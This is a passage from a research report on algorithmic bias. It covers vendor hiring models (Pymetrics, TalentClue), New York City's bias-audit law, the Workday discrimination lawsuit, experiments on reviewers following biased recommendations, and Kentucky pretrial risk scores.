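Outside researchers whom Pymetrics paid to inspect seven of its models found that the company constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. But the people who later applied may have differed from those in the training data.

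Bommasani and colleagues expect the missing data on race to make their totals too low, because the analysis drops positions with too little data and so misses some affected applicants. That is reasonable for the totals, but the percentages could be wrong in either direction, because employers that let the vendor ask about race may differ from those that refused.

The results also do not prove that any employer broke the law. Bommasani and colleagues could not determine how well the applicants would have done the jobs, or whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well. They do not know how hiring managers used the recommendations.

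### Rejection by every employer

Pymetrics reused game results for most of a year, so one bad performance counted in every application a person made through the vendor during that time. Forty-two models also served more than one employer. Someone who applied to two employers with the same model got the same score from both, although she might reasonably have expected separate assessments.

Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. If rejections had been independent and every position had the average rejection rate of 41.8%, the figure would have been about 3%. Bommasani and colleagues calculated a more exact baseline from the rejection rates of the positions people had applied to. For every number of applications, more people were rejected from every position they applied to than this baseline predicted. Even among those who applied to ten positions,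 4% got no recommendation.

Differences in ability could explain part of this pattern, since a weak candidate will do badly with many employers whether or not those employers share a vendor. Bommasani and colleagues compare their results with the field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, in which rejections by different employers looked independent. But that experiment used fictitious résumés designed to be equally appealing, with no weak candidates among them, so the comparison cannot show how much of the pattern comes from sharing a vendor.

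A simulation gives better evidence that these applicants were not unemployable. Pymetrics ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models, and at least 52 recommended each applicant, so by the vendor's own standard nobody was unsuitable for every job. The researchers then limited each applicant to the models that had already assessed them and other models that shared applicants with those. Under that limit, an applicant would have had to apply to 25 positions to bring the chance of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the rejections had been independent.

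Human approval could not have corrected this, because a recruiter had no way to know that a candidate missing from her list was also missing from every other employer's.

### Barcelona's employment agency

Galdón-Clavell analysed about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy at Barcelona Activa, from September 2017 to September 2022. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference small enough to be due to chance. It corresponds to an impact ratio of about 0.93. The agency's shortlisting rates were less even:

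| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Women did as well as men for low-paid and part-time work but worse for other work. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but 14.6% of those shortlisted. The average minimum salary was €1,147 lower for vacancies matched to women than for those matched to men, and women's vacancies paid less in 15 of 20 sectors.

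Candidates aged 55 and over do not appear in the data, although they make up 15.6% of the city's labour force. Perhaps they never registered, or searches excluded them, or someone removed them when preparing the data. An impact ratio could not have revealed their absence, because it compares only groups that are in the data.

These figures have weaknesses. The mid-salary ratio of 0.786 is only just below the four-fifths (0.8) threshold. The data do not include qualifications or experience, so the men matched to full-time jobs may have been better qualified on average. The same candidate can also appear in many pairings, which makes the results look more statistically certain than they are.

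The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Over the same period the overall rate halved, from about 18% to about 9%, which would have cut the gap to about three points even if women's chances relative to men's had stayed the same. Those relative chances also seem to have improved, with the impact ratio rising from about 0.69 to about 0.87 if the agency considered equal numbers of men and women. Nobody knows why, because neither TalentClue's matching method nor the agency's searches were open to inspection.

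Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas, which audits AI systems. She recommends that deployers monitor fairness continuously with support from independent evaluators, which would benefit organisations like Eticas. This is a reason for caution about her claim that overall results usually hide such disparities, though not for doubting the shortlisting figures. The pymetrics data offer a second example, but two cases are too few to show what is usual.

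Few other public systems have had an audit of this kind. Galdón-Clavell notes that in 2020 a court in The Hague found SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting possible welfare fraud, unlawful. The court based its ruling on the right to private life, so it did not need to establish how often the system wrongly flagged each group. Austria's employment service developed an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three tiers, using inputs that included gender and care obligations. Researchers evaluated parts of it with real data in 2025. Other researchers used records from Germany's employment service to test similar models that were never used in practice. For most benefits systems, there is little evidence of how the model and caseworkers together treat different groups.

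### New York City's audit law

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of hiring tools. Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year (New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, final rule, 2023). An independent auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race and for combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The law does not require an audit by age or disability. It also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool unless another law prevented it.

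New York City lets an employer rely on an audit of several employers' pooled records if the employer gave the auditor its own data or has never used the tool (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York City Issues Final Rule on AI Bias Audit Law*, 2023). According to Bommasani and colleagues, the city's worked example appears to merge all the records into one calculation. An audit of pymetrics done this way would have reported a ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants and missed all 82 positions.

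Many employers can also avoid the audit by citing human approval. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The law firm Fisher Phillips advises that employers fall outside the law if human managers play the predominant role in the decision. Two employers could therefore use the same model and have different duties, depending on how they describe their recruiters' work. The exemption treats an audit as unnecessary when a recruiter weighs other factors, but the employer does not have to show that the recruiter changes any of the model's recommendations.

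Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, measured how many employers had complied five months after the law took effect. They had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as if looking for work. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers with jobs open in the city at the time, they found 14 audits and 12 notices, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*.

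The 95% of employers without a published audit did not necessarily break the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or might have commissioned an audit and kept the result private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell a law-abiding employer from one that is hiding something.

Nearly all published audits reported ratios above 0.8. They are weak evidence of how common disparities are, since employers with bad results have a strong reason not to publish them. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year for a single continuing violation. A published ratio of 0.6 could help applicants bring a discrimination claim that costs the employer far more.

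The state comptroller, New York's chief auditor, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff telephoned the city's information line with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the department responsible. That department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

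Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the city accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why it receives so few complaints, or to set up a way of finding violations without them. The department said it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited limited resources. The lack of evidence is a weak argument, because a department that relies on complaints and does not receive most of them would see little evidence of non-compliance even if it were widespread. The New York City Council has since ordered a study of how these tools affect employees (*A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report*, 2026).

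### Who has to monitor, and who holds the records

New York places the duty to audit on the employer, which usually rents its tool and cannot inspect it. The EU's AI Act also gives vendors a duty to monitor. From December 2027, Article 72 will require providers of hiring systems to plan how they will collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. But as Galdón-Clavell points out, deployers generate much of the necessary data. To monitor its platform in Barcelona, TalentClue would need the agency's shortlists and the employers' hiring decisions, which even the agency does not systematically collect.

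When vendors and employers hold different records, people who suspect discrimination may be unable to get either set. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells recruitment software, alleging that its tools screen out applicants because of their race, age or disability. Workday denies this and says its tools consider only qualifications and do not make hiring decisions. In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) gave Mobley preliminary permission to represent other applicants aged 40 and over. The court said the central question is whether Workday's recommendation system has a disparate impact on these applicants.

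To answer it, Mobley and the other plaintiffs need to know who applied and whom the system recommended. On 29 May 2026, a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no legal right to obtain those data on demand. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) traces this to Workday's standard contract, under which customers own their data. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that the plaintiffs had also subpoenaed other companies for the data, and that some told them to ask Workday. The woman in the SCHUFA case faced a similar problem.

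The judge also refused to make Workday disclose its bias tests. She held that attorney-client privilege protected them because Workday's lawyers had chosen the data, the tests were for legal advice rather than business use, and Workday had not given the data to a regulator. Workday had advertised that it tests for bias, but this did not oblige it to reveal the results. Workday did have to produce the reports it gives the government on the make-up of its workforce, because it uses the same tools in its own hiring.

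Maatman and colleagues, who advise employers, recommend running bias tests under lawyers' direction to keep them confidential. A company may be more willing to look for bias if a bad result is unlikely to reach a plaintiff. But the judge's reasons also discourage companies from making full use of the tests, because a vendor that uses the results to correct a model, or sends them to a regulator, would have a weaker claim to privilege.

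If a company does not collect data on group membership, it has none to disclose in a lawsuit. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), the plaintiffs asked for the group membership of people in the data used to test Workday's models for bias. Workday replied that "no such data exists", and the court accepted this in a discovery order. However, CDF Labor Law warns that if an employer fails to keep data on adverse impact, a plaintiff or an enforcement agency may be able to infer adverse impact from the missing records.

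The court has not yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. In June 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday must face claims under California law even from people who applied for jobs outside California, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She also allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as gaps in employment. In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

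### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The age claims rest on the theory of disparate impact. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that on 23 April 2025, President Trump directed the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using that theory to enforce civil rights laws. The EEOC had supported Mobley earlier in the case and cited its own guidance on measuring adverse impact in AI hiring tools. It later deleted that guidance.

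The order has changed less than it might seem. Even before it, the EEOC had never itself sued over an employer's use of AI, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). Wright and colleagues mention a case the agency settled in 2023, but it concerned software that automatically rejected all older applicants, which can be challenged without a theory of disparate impact. The order does not stop private lawsuits, and Fisher Phillips expects it may prompt state agencies to bring more cases.

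In the June 2026 opinion described earlier, the Justice Department raised the concern that disparate impact pushes employers to make decisions by race, and this concern has some basis. Wright and colleagues observe that employers and developers have a strong incentive to aim for the four-fifths threshold, and the easiest way to reach a target ratio may be to take race into account. But an employer can also raise the ratio by dropping a requirement that the job does not need, which involves no decision about anyone's race. If the job does need the requirement, the employer has a defence.

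The dispute over the age claims is about how to read the federal age discrimination law. HR Dive reports that in January 2026 Workday argued that the law does not let job applicants sue over disparate impact, which two federal appeals courts had also held. AARP, which represents older Americans, told the court that it does, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*. Lin let the claims go ahead, but a higher court could still reject them after her final judgment.

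Bommasani and colleagues recommend that agencies use their investigative powers to obtain hiring vendors' records, since a vendor can track the same applicant across many employers. Federal agencies have little reason to do this while they are under orders not to act on unequal effects. That leaves states and private plaintiffs such as Mobley to seek the records. By May 2026, Mobley had spent a year trying to get Workday's bias tests and its customers' data from the company and had obtained neither.

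## Experiments in which people review biased recommendations

Audits of deployed systems rarely show what reviewers contribute, because nobody knows what the same people would have decided without the model's advice. In an experiment, researchers can choose how biased the advice will be, show it to some people but not others, and compare the two groups' decisions.

Early experiments used criminal risk scores. In 2019 Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online participants to predict defendants' behaviour. Participants who saw a risk score still predicted less accurately than the score alone, and the score raised their risk estimates more for Black defendants than for white ones. Later researchers varied how biased the advice was.

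### Résumé screening with set degrees of bias

Wilson and colleagues recruited people in the United States through the online platform Prolific to screen résumés for 16 occupations. Half the occupations were high-status, such as construction manager, and half were low-status, such as housekeeper. In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. Earlier raters had judged these four candidates' work histories about equally good. The fifth candidate was unqualified. The résumés signaled race almost entirely through names and club memberships, and all the candidates were men.

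Each participant completed one scenario without advice, then three with simulated advice in random order. Neutral advice recommended one white candidate and one non-white candidate. Extremely biased advice recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the other. Moderately biased advice either matched the rates at which three real language models had favored white candidates or reversed those rates. The researchers discarded the 15% of scenarios in which someone chose the unqualified candidate, and others in which an error had distorted the advice. This left 1,526 scenarios from 528 people.

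Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two people of one race and one of the other. The researchers therefore measured how often people chose both white candidates:

| Advice | High-status jobs: advice favoured white candidates | High-status jobs: people did | Low-status jobs: advice favoured white candidates | Low-status jobs: people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
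| Neutral | 50% | 48.8% | 50% | 53.7% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderate bias towards others | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Extreme bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Extreme bias towards others | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

Without advice, or with neutral advice, people chose white and other candidates at about the same rate, and the two conditions did not differ significantly. When the advice was moderately biased, people's choices stayed within about six points of it, and again the differences were not significant. People measurably resisted only extreme bias, and even then they went along with it in 85% to 91% of scenarios.

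The disparity looks smaller as an impact ratio because everyone had to choose at least one candidate of each race, so the ratio could not fall below 0.5. If 90.4% of people choose both white candidates, then 95% of white candidates and 55% of the others get an interview, a ratio of 0.58. Moderate bias towards white candidates in high-status jobs gave a ratio of 0.71. Both ratios are below the four-fifths threshold.

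The evidence is stronger for extreme bias than for moderate bias. Choices under extreme bias differed significantly from both choices without advice and choices with neutral advice. In three of the four moderate conditions, one of those two differences was not significant.

This behaviour is not clearly automation bias. The four candidates were equally good and nothing in their files contradicted the advice, so a reviewer who had to turn one down could reasonably follow the recommendation. But if the model favours one race in most such ties and reviewers follow it, their individually defensible choices add up to a large racial disparity.

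Biased advice influenced even people who thought poorly of it. Among participants who later rated its quality as poor, extreme bias against white candidates for high-status jobs still cut the share choosing both white candidates by about 45 percentage points. Among those who said the advice had not been important to their decisions, extreme advice that matched stereotypes, recommending white candidates for high-status jobs and others for low-status jobs, moved choices by 4 points on average, while extreme advice that contradicted stereotypes moved them by 49.

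These exploratory results suggest that people are more alert to familiar kinds of discrimination. If so, reviewers may be poorly prepared to notice bias in current language models, since most of the later models that Gao and colleagues tested favoured Black names.

Wilson and colleagues also gave participants an implicit association test, which many employers use in training on unconscious bias. It measures how quickly someone sorts words or pictures into paired categories, in this case racial groups and high or low status. People who took the test before screening résumés were about 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job. The interaction between job status and task order was significant, but no pairwise comparison was, so this is weak evidence for any particular job or group. The interaction also covered all types of advice, including no advice, so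 the test may have changed people's choices in general without making them better at resisting a biased model. Participants' scores on the test did not predict their choices.

### Hiring and banking professionals

In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment in which 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between applicants. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

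The applicants were 528 members of the public who had already completed two tasks for the researchers. They had added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for a job, and decided how much to pay back on a loan that had tripled in value. The researchers used the results to train a fair and a discriminatory model for each sector. All the models used age, education, income and an interview score. The discriminatory models also used sex and nationality, and favoured men and Germans.

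Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times, either alone or with one of the models. The screen showed an overall grade for each applicant and a grade for each characteristic, so users of the discriminatory model could see that it added marks for being male. The researchers also warned these users that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate. They paid the professionals according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

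The professionals followed the fair and discriminatory models equally often, and neither very often. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two levels higher, people chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The centre's two summaries describe these results differently, but both fit the data. The first, EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". The later one, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), emphasised that overseers were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one.

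Advice that influences reviewers only weakly can still matter if it always favors the same group. Suppose reviewers choose between one man and one woman many times, and the advice leads them to choose the man in 55% of cases. The women's selection rate is then 45%, and the impact ratio is 0.82, barely above the four-fifths threshold.

Without advice, the professionals favoured women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared with the fair model. The discriminatory model moved choices towards men, but the study's two accounts differ on how far. The conference paper reports overall discrimination against women. A detailed analysis in the full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), instead describes less discrimination against men overall, and a bias against women among male professionals. The discriminatory model also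 made people less likely to choose Italians, and the fair model did not remove German professionals' bias against Italians.

Afterwards, users of the two models rated them equally fair, although the researchers had told each user which model they had. How much people said they relied on the advice did not predict how often they followed it. An employer therefore cannot learn much about its reviewers by asking them whether a model is fair or whether they depend on it.

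Hiring professionals would also have chosen better performers on average if they had followed the discriminatory model. The applicants they chose solved about 60 sums on average, compared with 61 for those recommended by the fair model and 65 for those recommended by the discriminatory model. A reviewer who wants the best result for her employer may therefore have a reason to accept discriminatory advice.

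The researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals, who generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. Some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy. One said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Interviewees also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a model. Thirteen volunteers cannot show how common these views are, but the interviews raise a problem that better detection would not solve, because a reviewer may recognise that a model favours men and still not think it is her job to correct it.

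It is unclear why these professionals followed advice so much less than Wilson and colleagues' participants did. Their relevant experience and the money they had at stake may explain it, but so may differences in the task. The applicants they chose between differed in age, education and income, so the professionals had their own reasons to prefer one. Before choosing, they had also stated which sex and nationality they preferred and seen a summary of their answers, which may have encouraged them to act on those preferences.

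### Experiments in which people reduced the bias

In a German experiment, people partly corrected a biased model. In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) asked 260 people to help select a manager and a software developer. For each job, participants saw eight male applicants on one page, each with a photo, a short career history and a suitability score from 0% to 100% that participants could change. Half the participants saw unbiased scores, while the rest saw scores that were about 10% lower for Turkish applicants than for equally qualified German applicants.

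People changed the biased scores by an average of 11.8 points per job, compared with 9.5 for the unbiased scores. Their changes to the biased scores mostly countered the bias. They narrowed the gap between matched German and Turkish applicants by an average of about six points across the four pairs, which was more than half of the gap. They also shifted the unbiased scores by almost two points in favour of the Turkish applicants, so not all of the six points was a response to the bias. The correction was largest for one pair of applicants for the manager's job and very small for one pair of software developers.

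When asked, only 41% of the people who saw biased scores said that the algorithm had favoured Germans. Of those who saw unbiased scores, 12% said the same, which suggests that some of the 41% were guessing. People who changed the biased scores more were no more likely to report bias. Some participants may have corrected individual scores that did not match the career histories without realising that the errors affected one group.

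The algorithm then presented two finalists, who were never Turkish in the biased version. Participants could not replace them, but they could say which factors they would have weighted more heavily. Across both versions, participants expressed dissatisfaction 286 times. They asked for more experienced applicants 101 times and for applicants from different backgrounds only 44 times. An employer monitoring these complaints would have seen little sign that ethnicity was the problem.

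An earlier experiment found that the effect on bias depended on which model made the recommendations. In *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022) showed online participants eight short biographies and asked them to pick the four that described people in a given occupation, such as surgeon. The other four described people in a similar occupation, such as physician. Some participants received recommendations from a neural network, and others from a simpler model based on which words appeared in the text. The screen looked the same in both cases.

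Peng and colleagues measured bias as the true positive rate for women minus the rate for men, so a positive figure favours women. These are three of the six occupations they tested, in percentage points:

| Occupation | People alone | Neural network alone | People with the neural network | Word model alone | People with the word model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paralegal | +9 | +11 | +3 | +23 | +15 |
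| Teacher | +10 | +3 | +2 | +4 | +7 |
| Surgeon | −6 | −7 | −3 | −16 | −16 |

For paralegals, people and the neural network each significantly favoured women on their own, but together they showed no significant bias. For surgeons, people alone showed no significant bias, but with the word model they favoured men as much as the model did. Measuring a model's bias and its reviewers' bias separately would not have predicted either result.

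The difference seems to come from how readily people accepted mistakes. When the word model gave a wrong answer about surgeons, people agreed with it 81% of the time, compared with 65% for the neural network and 56% for random recommendations. Peng and colleagues suggest that people found the word model's choices easier to understand, but they did not test this. If they are right, people could find it harder to correct a model whose mistakes look sensible.

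### Anchoring and prejudice

Anchoring, the tendency to keep an estimate close to a number already seen, could explain why the German participants removed only part of the gap. If a fair score would be 80 and the model gives 70, a reviewer who thinks 70 is too low may stop at 76. Participants also changed the software developers' scores less than the managers'. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach suggest that participants knew less about the developer's job and so relied more on the model's score. But no group scored applicants without first seeing the model's scores, so the experiment could not measure how much those scores influenced participants.

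People may also follow advice selectively, when it suits their prejudices. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach describe a 2023 study by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who called this selective adherence. Participants in that study did not generally defer to an algorithm, but they were more likely to rely on its negative assessments of people from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. If so, reviewers would correct a model's bias against groups they like but not against groups they dislike.

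The other experiments give this idea only limited support. In the German study, people with more negative feelings towards Turkish people were less likely to notice the bias, but those feelings explained only about 5% of the variation and had no detectable effect on how much people changed the scores. Wilson and colleagues found that neither people's implicit associations nor their stated beliefs about race and status helped predict their choices.

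The results from the professionals only partly support Gaudeul and colleagues' conclusion that people followed the discriminatory model more when it agreed with their preferences. Consistent with that conclusion, the model's bias toward men influenced male professionals more than female ones. However, its bias toward Germans changed the choices of Italian professionals most, although they had shown no bias against Italians when deciding alone. The preferences people had stated beforehand also affected their choices about equally with and without advice.

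Prejudice may therefore strengthen the effect of biased advice, but the effect does not seem to require it. Even if an employer selected unprejudiced reviewers, their decisions could still reproduce the model's bias.

### Why bias is hard to see case by case

A single recommendation can usually be explained without bias. If two of four equally good candidates are white and a fair model recommends two of the four at random, it will recommend both white candidates one time in six. Each participant in Wilson and colleagues' experiment saw only one scenario with extreme bias, so even a careful person had weak grounds for suspecting bias.

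A biased score is just as hard to recognise. Suppose a model takes 10 points off every woman's score, and a reviewer's own assessment of a file typically differs from a fair score by 15 points in either direction. If the reviewer thinks a woman scored at 60 should have 70, that difference is well within her usual disagreement with the model. Bias of this size would stand out if she scored 50 men and 50 women of similar ability herself and compared her average disagreement with the model for each group. The two averages would differ by about 10 points, with a random error of only about 3. But recording scores and comparing them by group is monitoring, which case-by-case approval doesn't include.

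Conditions in the German study were unusually favourable for noticing bias. Applicants with almost identical careers appeared on the same page, so participants could compare their scores directly, yet most did not report the bias. A recruiter who opens one file at a time cannot compare scores as easily. The AI's written reasons may not help either, since Karvonen and Marks found that such reasons can omit the influence of race and sex.

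Making the bias visible may not be enough to correct it, though. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the professionals could see the grade for sex on the screen, but they followed the discriminatory model as often as the fair one.

### How far the results apply to real decisions

Most participants outside the Joint Research Centre's study were not recruiters. In the German experiment, 46% were students and 79% had no experience in human resources. Professionals might take more care than these participants. However, the 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany earned no more with a model's help than without it, so expertise did not make them good at using advice. Recruiters can do better with a system they use at work. Kaya and Bogers found that recruiters at Jobindex narrowed the gender gap in the system's recommendations.

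Using equally qualified candidates makes bias easy to measure, but it leaves out cases where a model rejects a clearly better candidate because of her race. Reviewers would then have evidence against the recommendation, and might override it more often than Wilson and colleagues' participants did. The 90% acceptance rate in their study therefore may not hold for all biased recommendations. It applies best to close decisions, which may be common when a model has already removed the weakest applicants.

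The finding that people are unbiased without advice may not hold in other settings either. The professionals in Italy and Germany had their own preferences, as did Peng and colleagues' participants. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 non-experts to make parole decisions, using copies of the same criminal records for Black and white men and women. Participants' decisions were more biased by sex and ethnicity when they worked alone than when they had balanced advice and a visual explanation of possible ethnic bias. Because the advice was balanced, the experiment does not show whether people would correct a biased model. But where reviewers are already biased, fair advice can improve their decisions, and comparing the model with an ideal, unbiased reviewer would make it look worse than it is.

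The stakes were also low, since nobody lost a real job and Wilson and colleagues paid participants the same amount whatever they chose. A recruiter who has to defend a rejection might read the file more carefully, or might follow the model because that decision is easier to defend.

Participants' exposure was also brief, with at most four screening scenarios in Wilson and colleagues' study and 12 pairs in the Joint Research Centre's. Over several months, a reviewer could learn to recognise patterns in a model's recommendations, or could stop checking recommendations that had become routine.

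## Judges who may override a risk score

Judges work with the same risk score for years and their decisions put people in jail, so court records can show what reviewers do outside a short, low-stakes experiment. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial and on what conditions. One option is money bail, which keeps the defendant in jail unless he pays. In 2018 a Kentucky judge set bail at $7,500 for Keith White, whom police had arrested on drug, traffic and gun charges. White could not pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial (McKay 2025, *Who decides?*).

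A pretrial risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again if released, which researchers call pretrial misconduct. Courts provide unusually good evidence about reviewers because they record the recommendation and the judge's decision separately, and later record missed court dates and new arrests. Many courts also assign judges by shift, so researchers can compare strict and lenient judges as described earlier. Bail has the narrow legal purpose of bringing people back to court and protecting the public, so the standard for a good decision is clearer than in hiring. However, arrest records partly reflect how police treat different groups.

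### Adding a recommendation in Kentucky

In spring 2011, Kentucky calculated its risk score from 12 yes-or-no questions. A defendant got seven points if he already had a case pending, and two points each for past misdemeanour convictions, a history of drug or alcohol abuse, and having no settled local address. A defendant with all four had 13 points, the highest score that counted as moderate risk. A past felony conviction would have added one point and made him high risk. A court official described the case to the judge by phone and could mention the risk level but not the points. The judge then decided within a few minutes.

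That June, a new state law recommended that judges set no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. The law did not change the score, and it made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used about 131,000 cases to isolate the effect of the recommendation. Before the law, judges set no money bail for 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants. The law raised this share by about 15 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants, whose treatment barely changed.

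The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some of the increase may have come from the score. Albright estimated how often judges used the risk level before the law by looking at the border between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. Crossing that border changed the rate of lenient bail by 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after. This suggests that judges had been using the label in about 80% of cases (7.9 ÷ 9.9).

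At the border between moderate and high risk, both the label and the recommendation change. The difference in lenient bail rates across that border grew from 6.5 percentage points before the law to 12.7 after it, an increase of 6.2 points. At most 1.6 of those points could come from judges newly hearing the label, so the recommendation accounts for 4.6 to 6.2 points. Since 16% of defendants just above the border received lenient bail, the recommendation increased leniency in these marginal cases by 30% to 40%.

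Most judges already knew the risk level, so they learned little new about the defendant from the recommendation. Even when a defendant faced only a misdemeanour charge and had no risk points, the rate of lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. Albright suggests that the recommendation protected judges from blame, because a judge could say she had followed the legislature's advice if a released defendant committed a crime. The results fit this explanation but do not prove it, since judges may also have respected the legislature's wishes or found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing.

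Under any of these explanations, the choice of cut-off affects who goes to jail even if the score is accurate. Kentucky recommended leniency for everyone below 14 points. Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing.

### Who benefited from the leniency

An earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024), compares Black and white defendants. Before the law, judges gave lenient bail to about 31% of white defendants and 30% of Black defendants. The law raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for low-risk and moderate-risk white defendants, but by 9.4 points for Black defendants in the same risk categories. The difference also appeared between Black and white defendants with identical scores.

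Black defendants had higher risk scores on average, so even if every judge had followed the recommendations, their rate of lenient bail would have been 3.3 percentage points lower than that of white defendants. The actual gap was 9.3 points. The recommendations therefore account for about a third of the gap, and the judges' departures from them account for the rest.

One explanation is that individual judges treated their Black and white defendants differently. Megan Stevenson, a legal scholar who has studied the Kentucky law, discussed a 2019 study with The Intercept (2020) and said that judges took "moderate risk" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black defendants.

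Albright's 2024 analysis suggests that the racial difference came mostly from differences between judges, and less from individual judges treating defendants differently by race. About 75% of the difference disappeared once the analysis allowed each judge to respond differently to the law, and the remainder was not statistically significant. Judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, regardless of the defendant's race.

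Suppose one judge sees 950 white and 50 Black defendants, and another sees 500 of each. Both give lenient bail to 30% of defendants. After the law, the first judge raises this rate to 50% and the second to 35%, each for both groups. The combined rate is then about 45% for white defendants and 36% for Black defendants, although neither judge treats the two groups differently. Training each judge to be even-handed would not close this gap. To find it, the state would have to compare how often different judges override the risk score.

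The sizes of these effects are uncertain. The estimates by race include any effect of judges newly considering the risk level, and the 2025 version of the paper leaves the racial comparison out of its main text. Stevenson's own 2018 study of the law also found that judges with more white defendants became more lenient. Once she allowed for trends that differed between courts, the law had no remaining effect on racial disparities in release.

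Stevenson also found that judges changed how they set bail when the law took effect, but drifted back towards their old habits over the following years. An evaluation that stopped after a few months would have overstated the law's lasting effect. The law also increased releases by much less than the change in bail decisions might suggest.

### Comparing judges with an algorithm at the same release rate

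Albright measured whether judges followed the advice, but not whether they were right to override it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) addressed that question in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city, one of the first places in the country to adopt a pretrial risk score.

Judges there received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, and a recommendation to release or detain. The report also contained information that the algorithm did not use, such as details of the charge and a court officer's concerns. Judges usually decided from this report before the hearing, which took place by video and generally lasted less than five minutes. They overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

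A judge may override the algorithm for two reasons. She may agree with it about who is riskiest but want to release more or fewer people, or she may disagree with it about who is riskiest. Angelova and colleagues wanted to test only her predictions, so they compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate:

difference = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

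Both rates count only released defendants. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 14 of them commit misconduct, a rate of 17.5%. If only 11 of the 80 defendants with the lowest scores would have committed misconduct, the algorithm's rate is 13.75%, and the judge did worse by 3.75 percentage points. A stricter judge who released only the 60 defendants with the lowest scores would also override many recommendations, but her difference would be zero because the algorithm would release the same 60 if it released that many.

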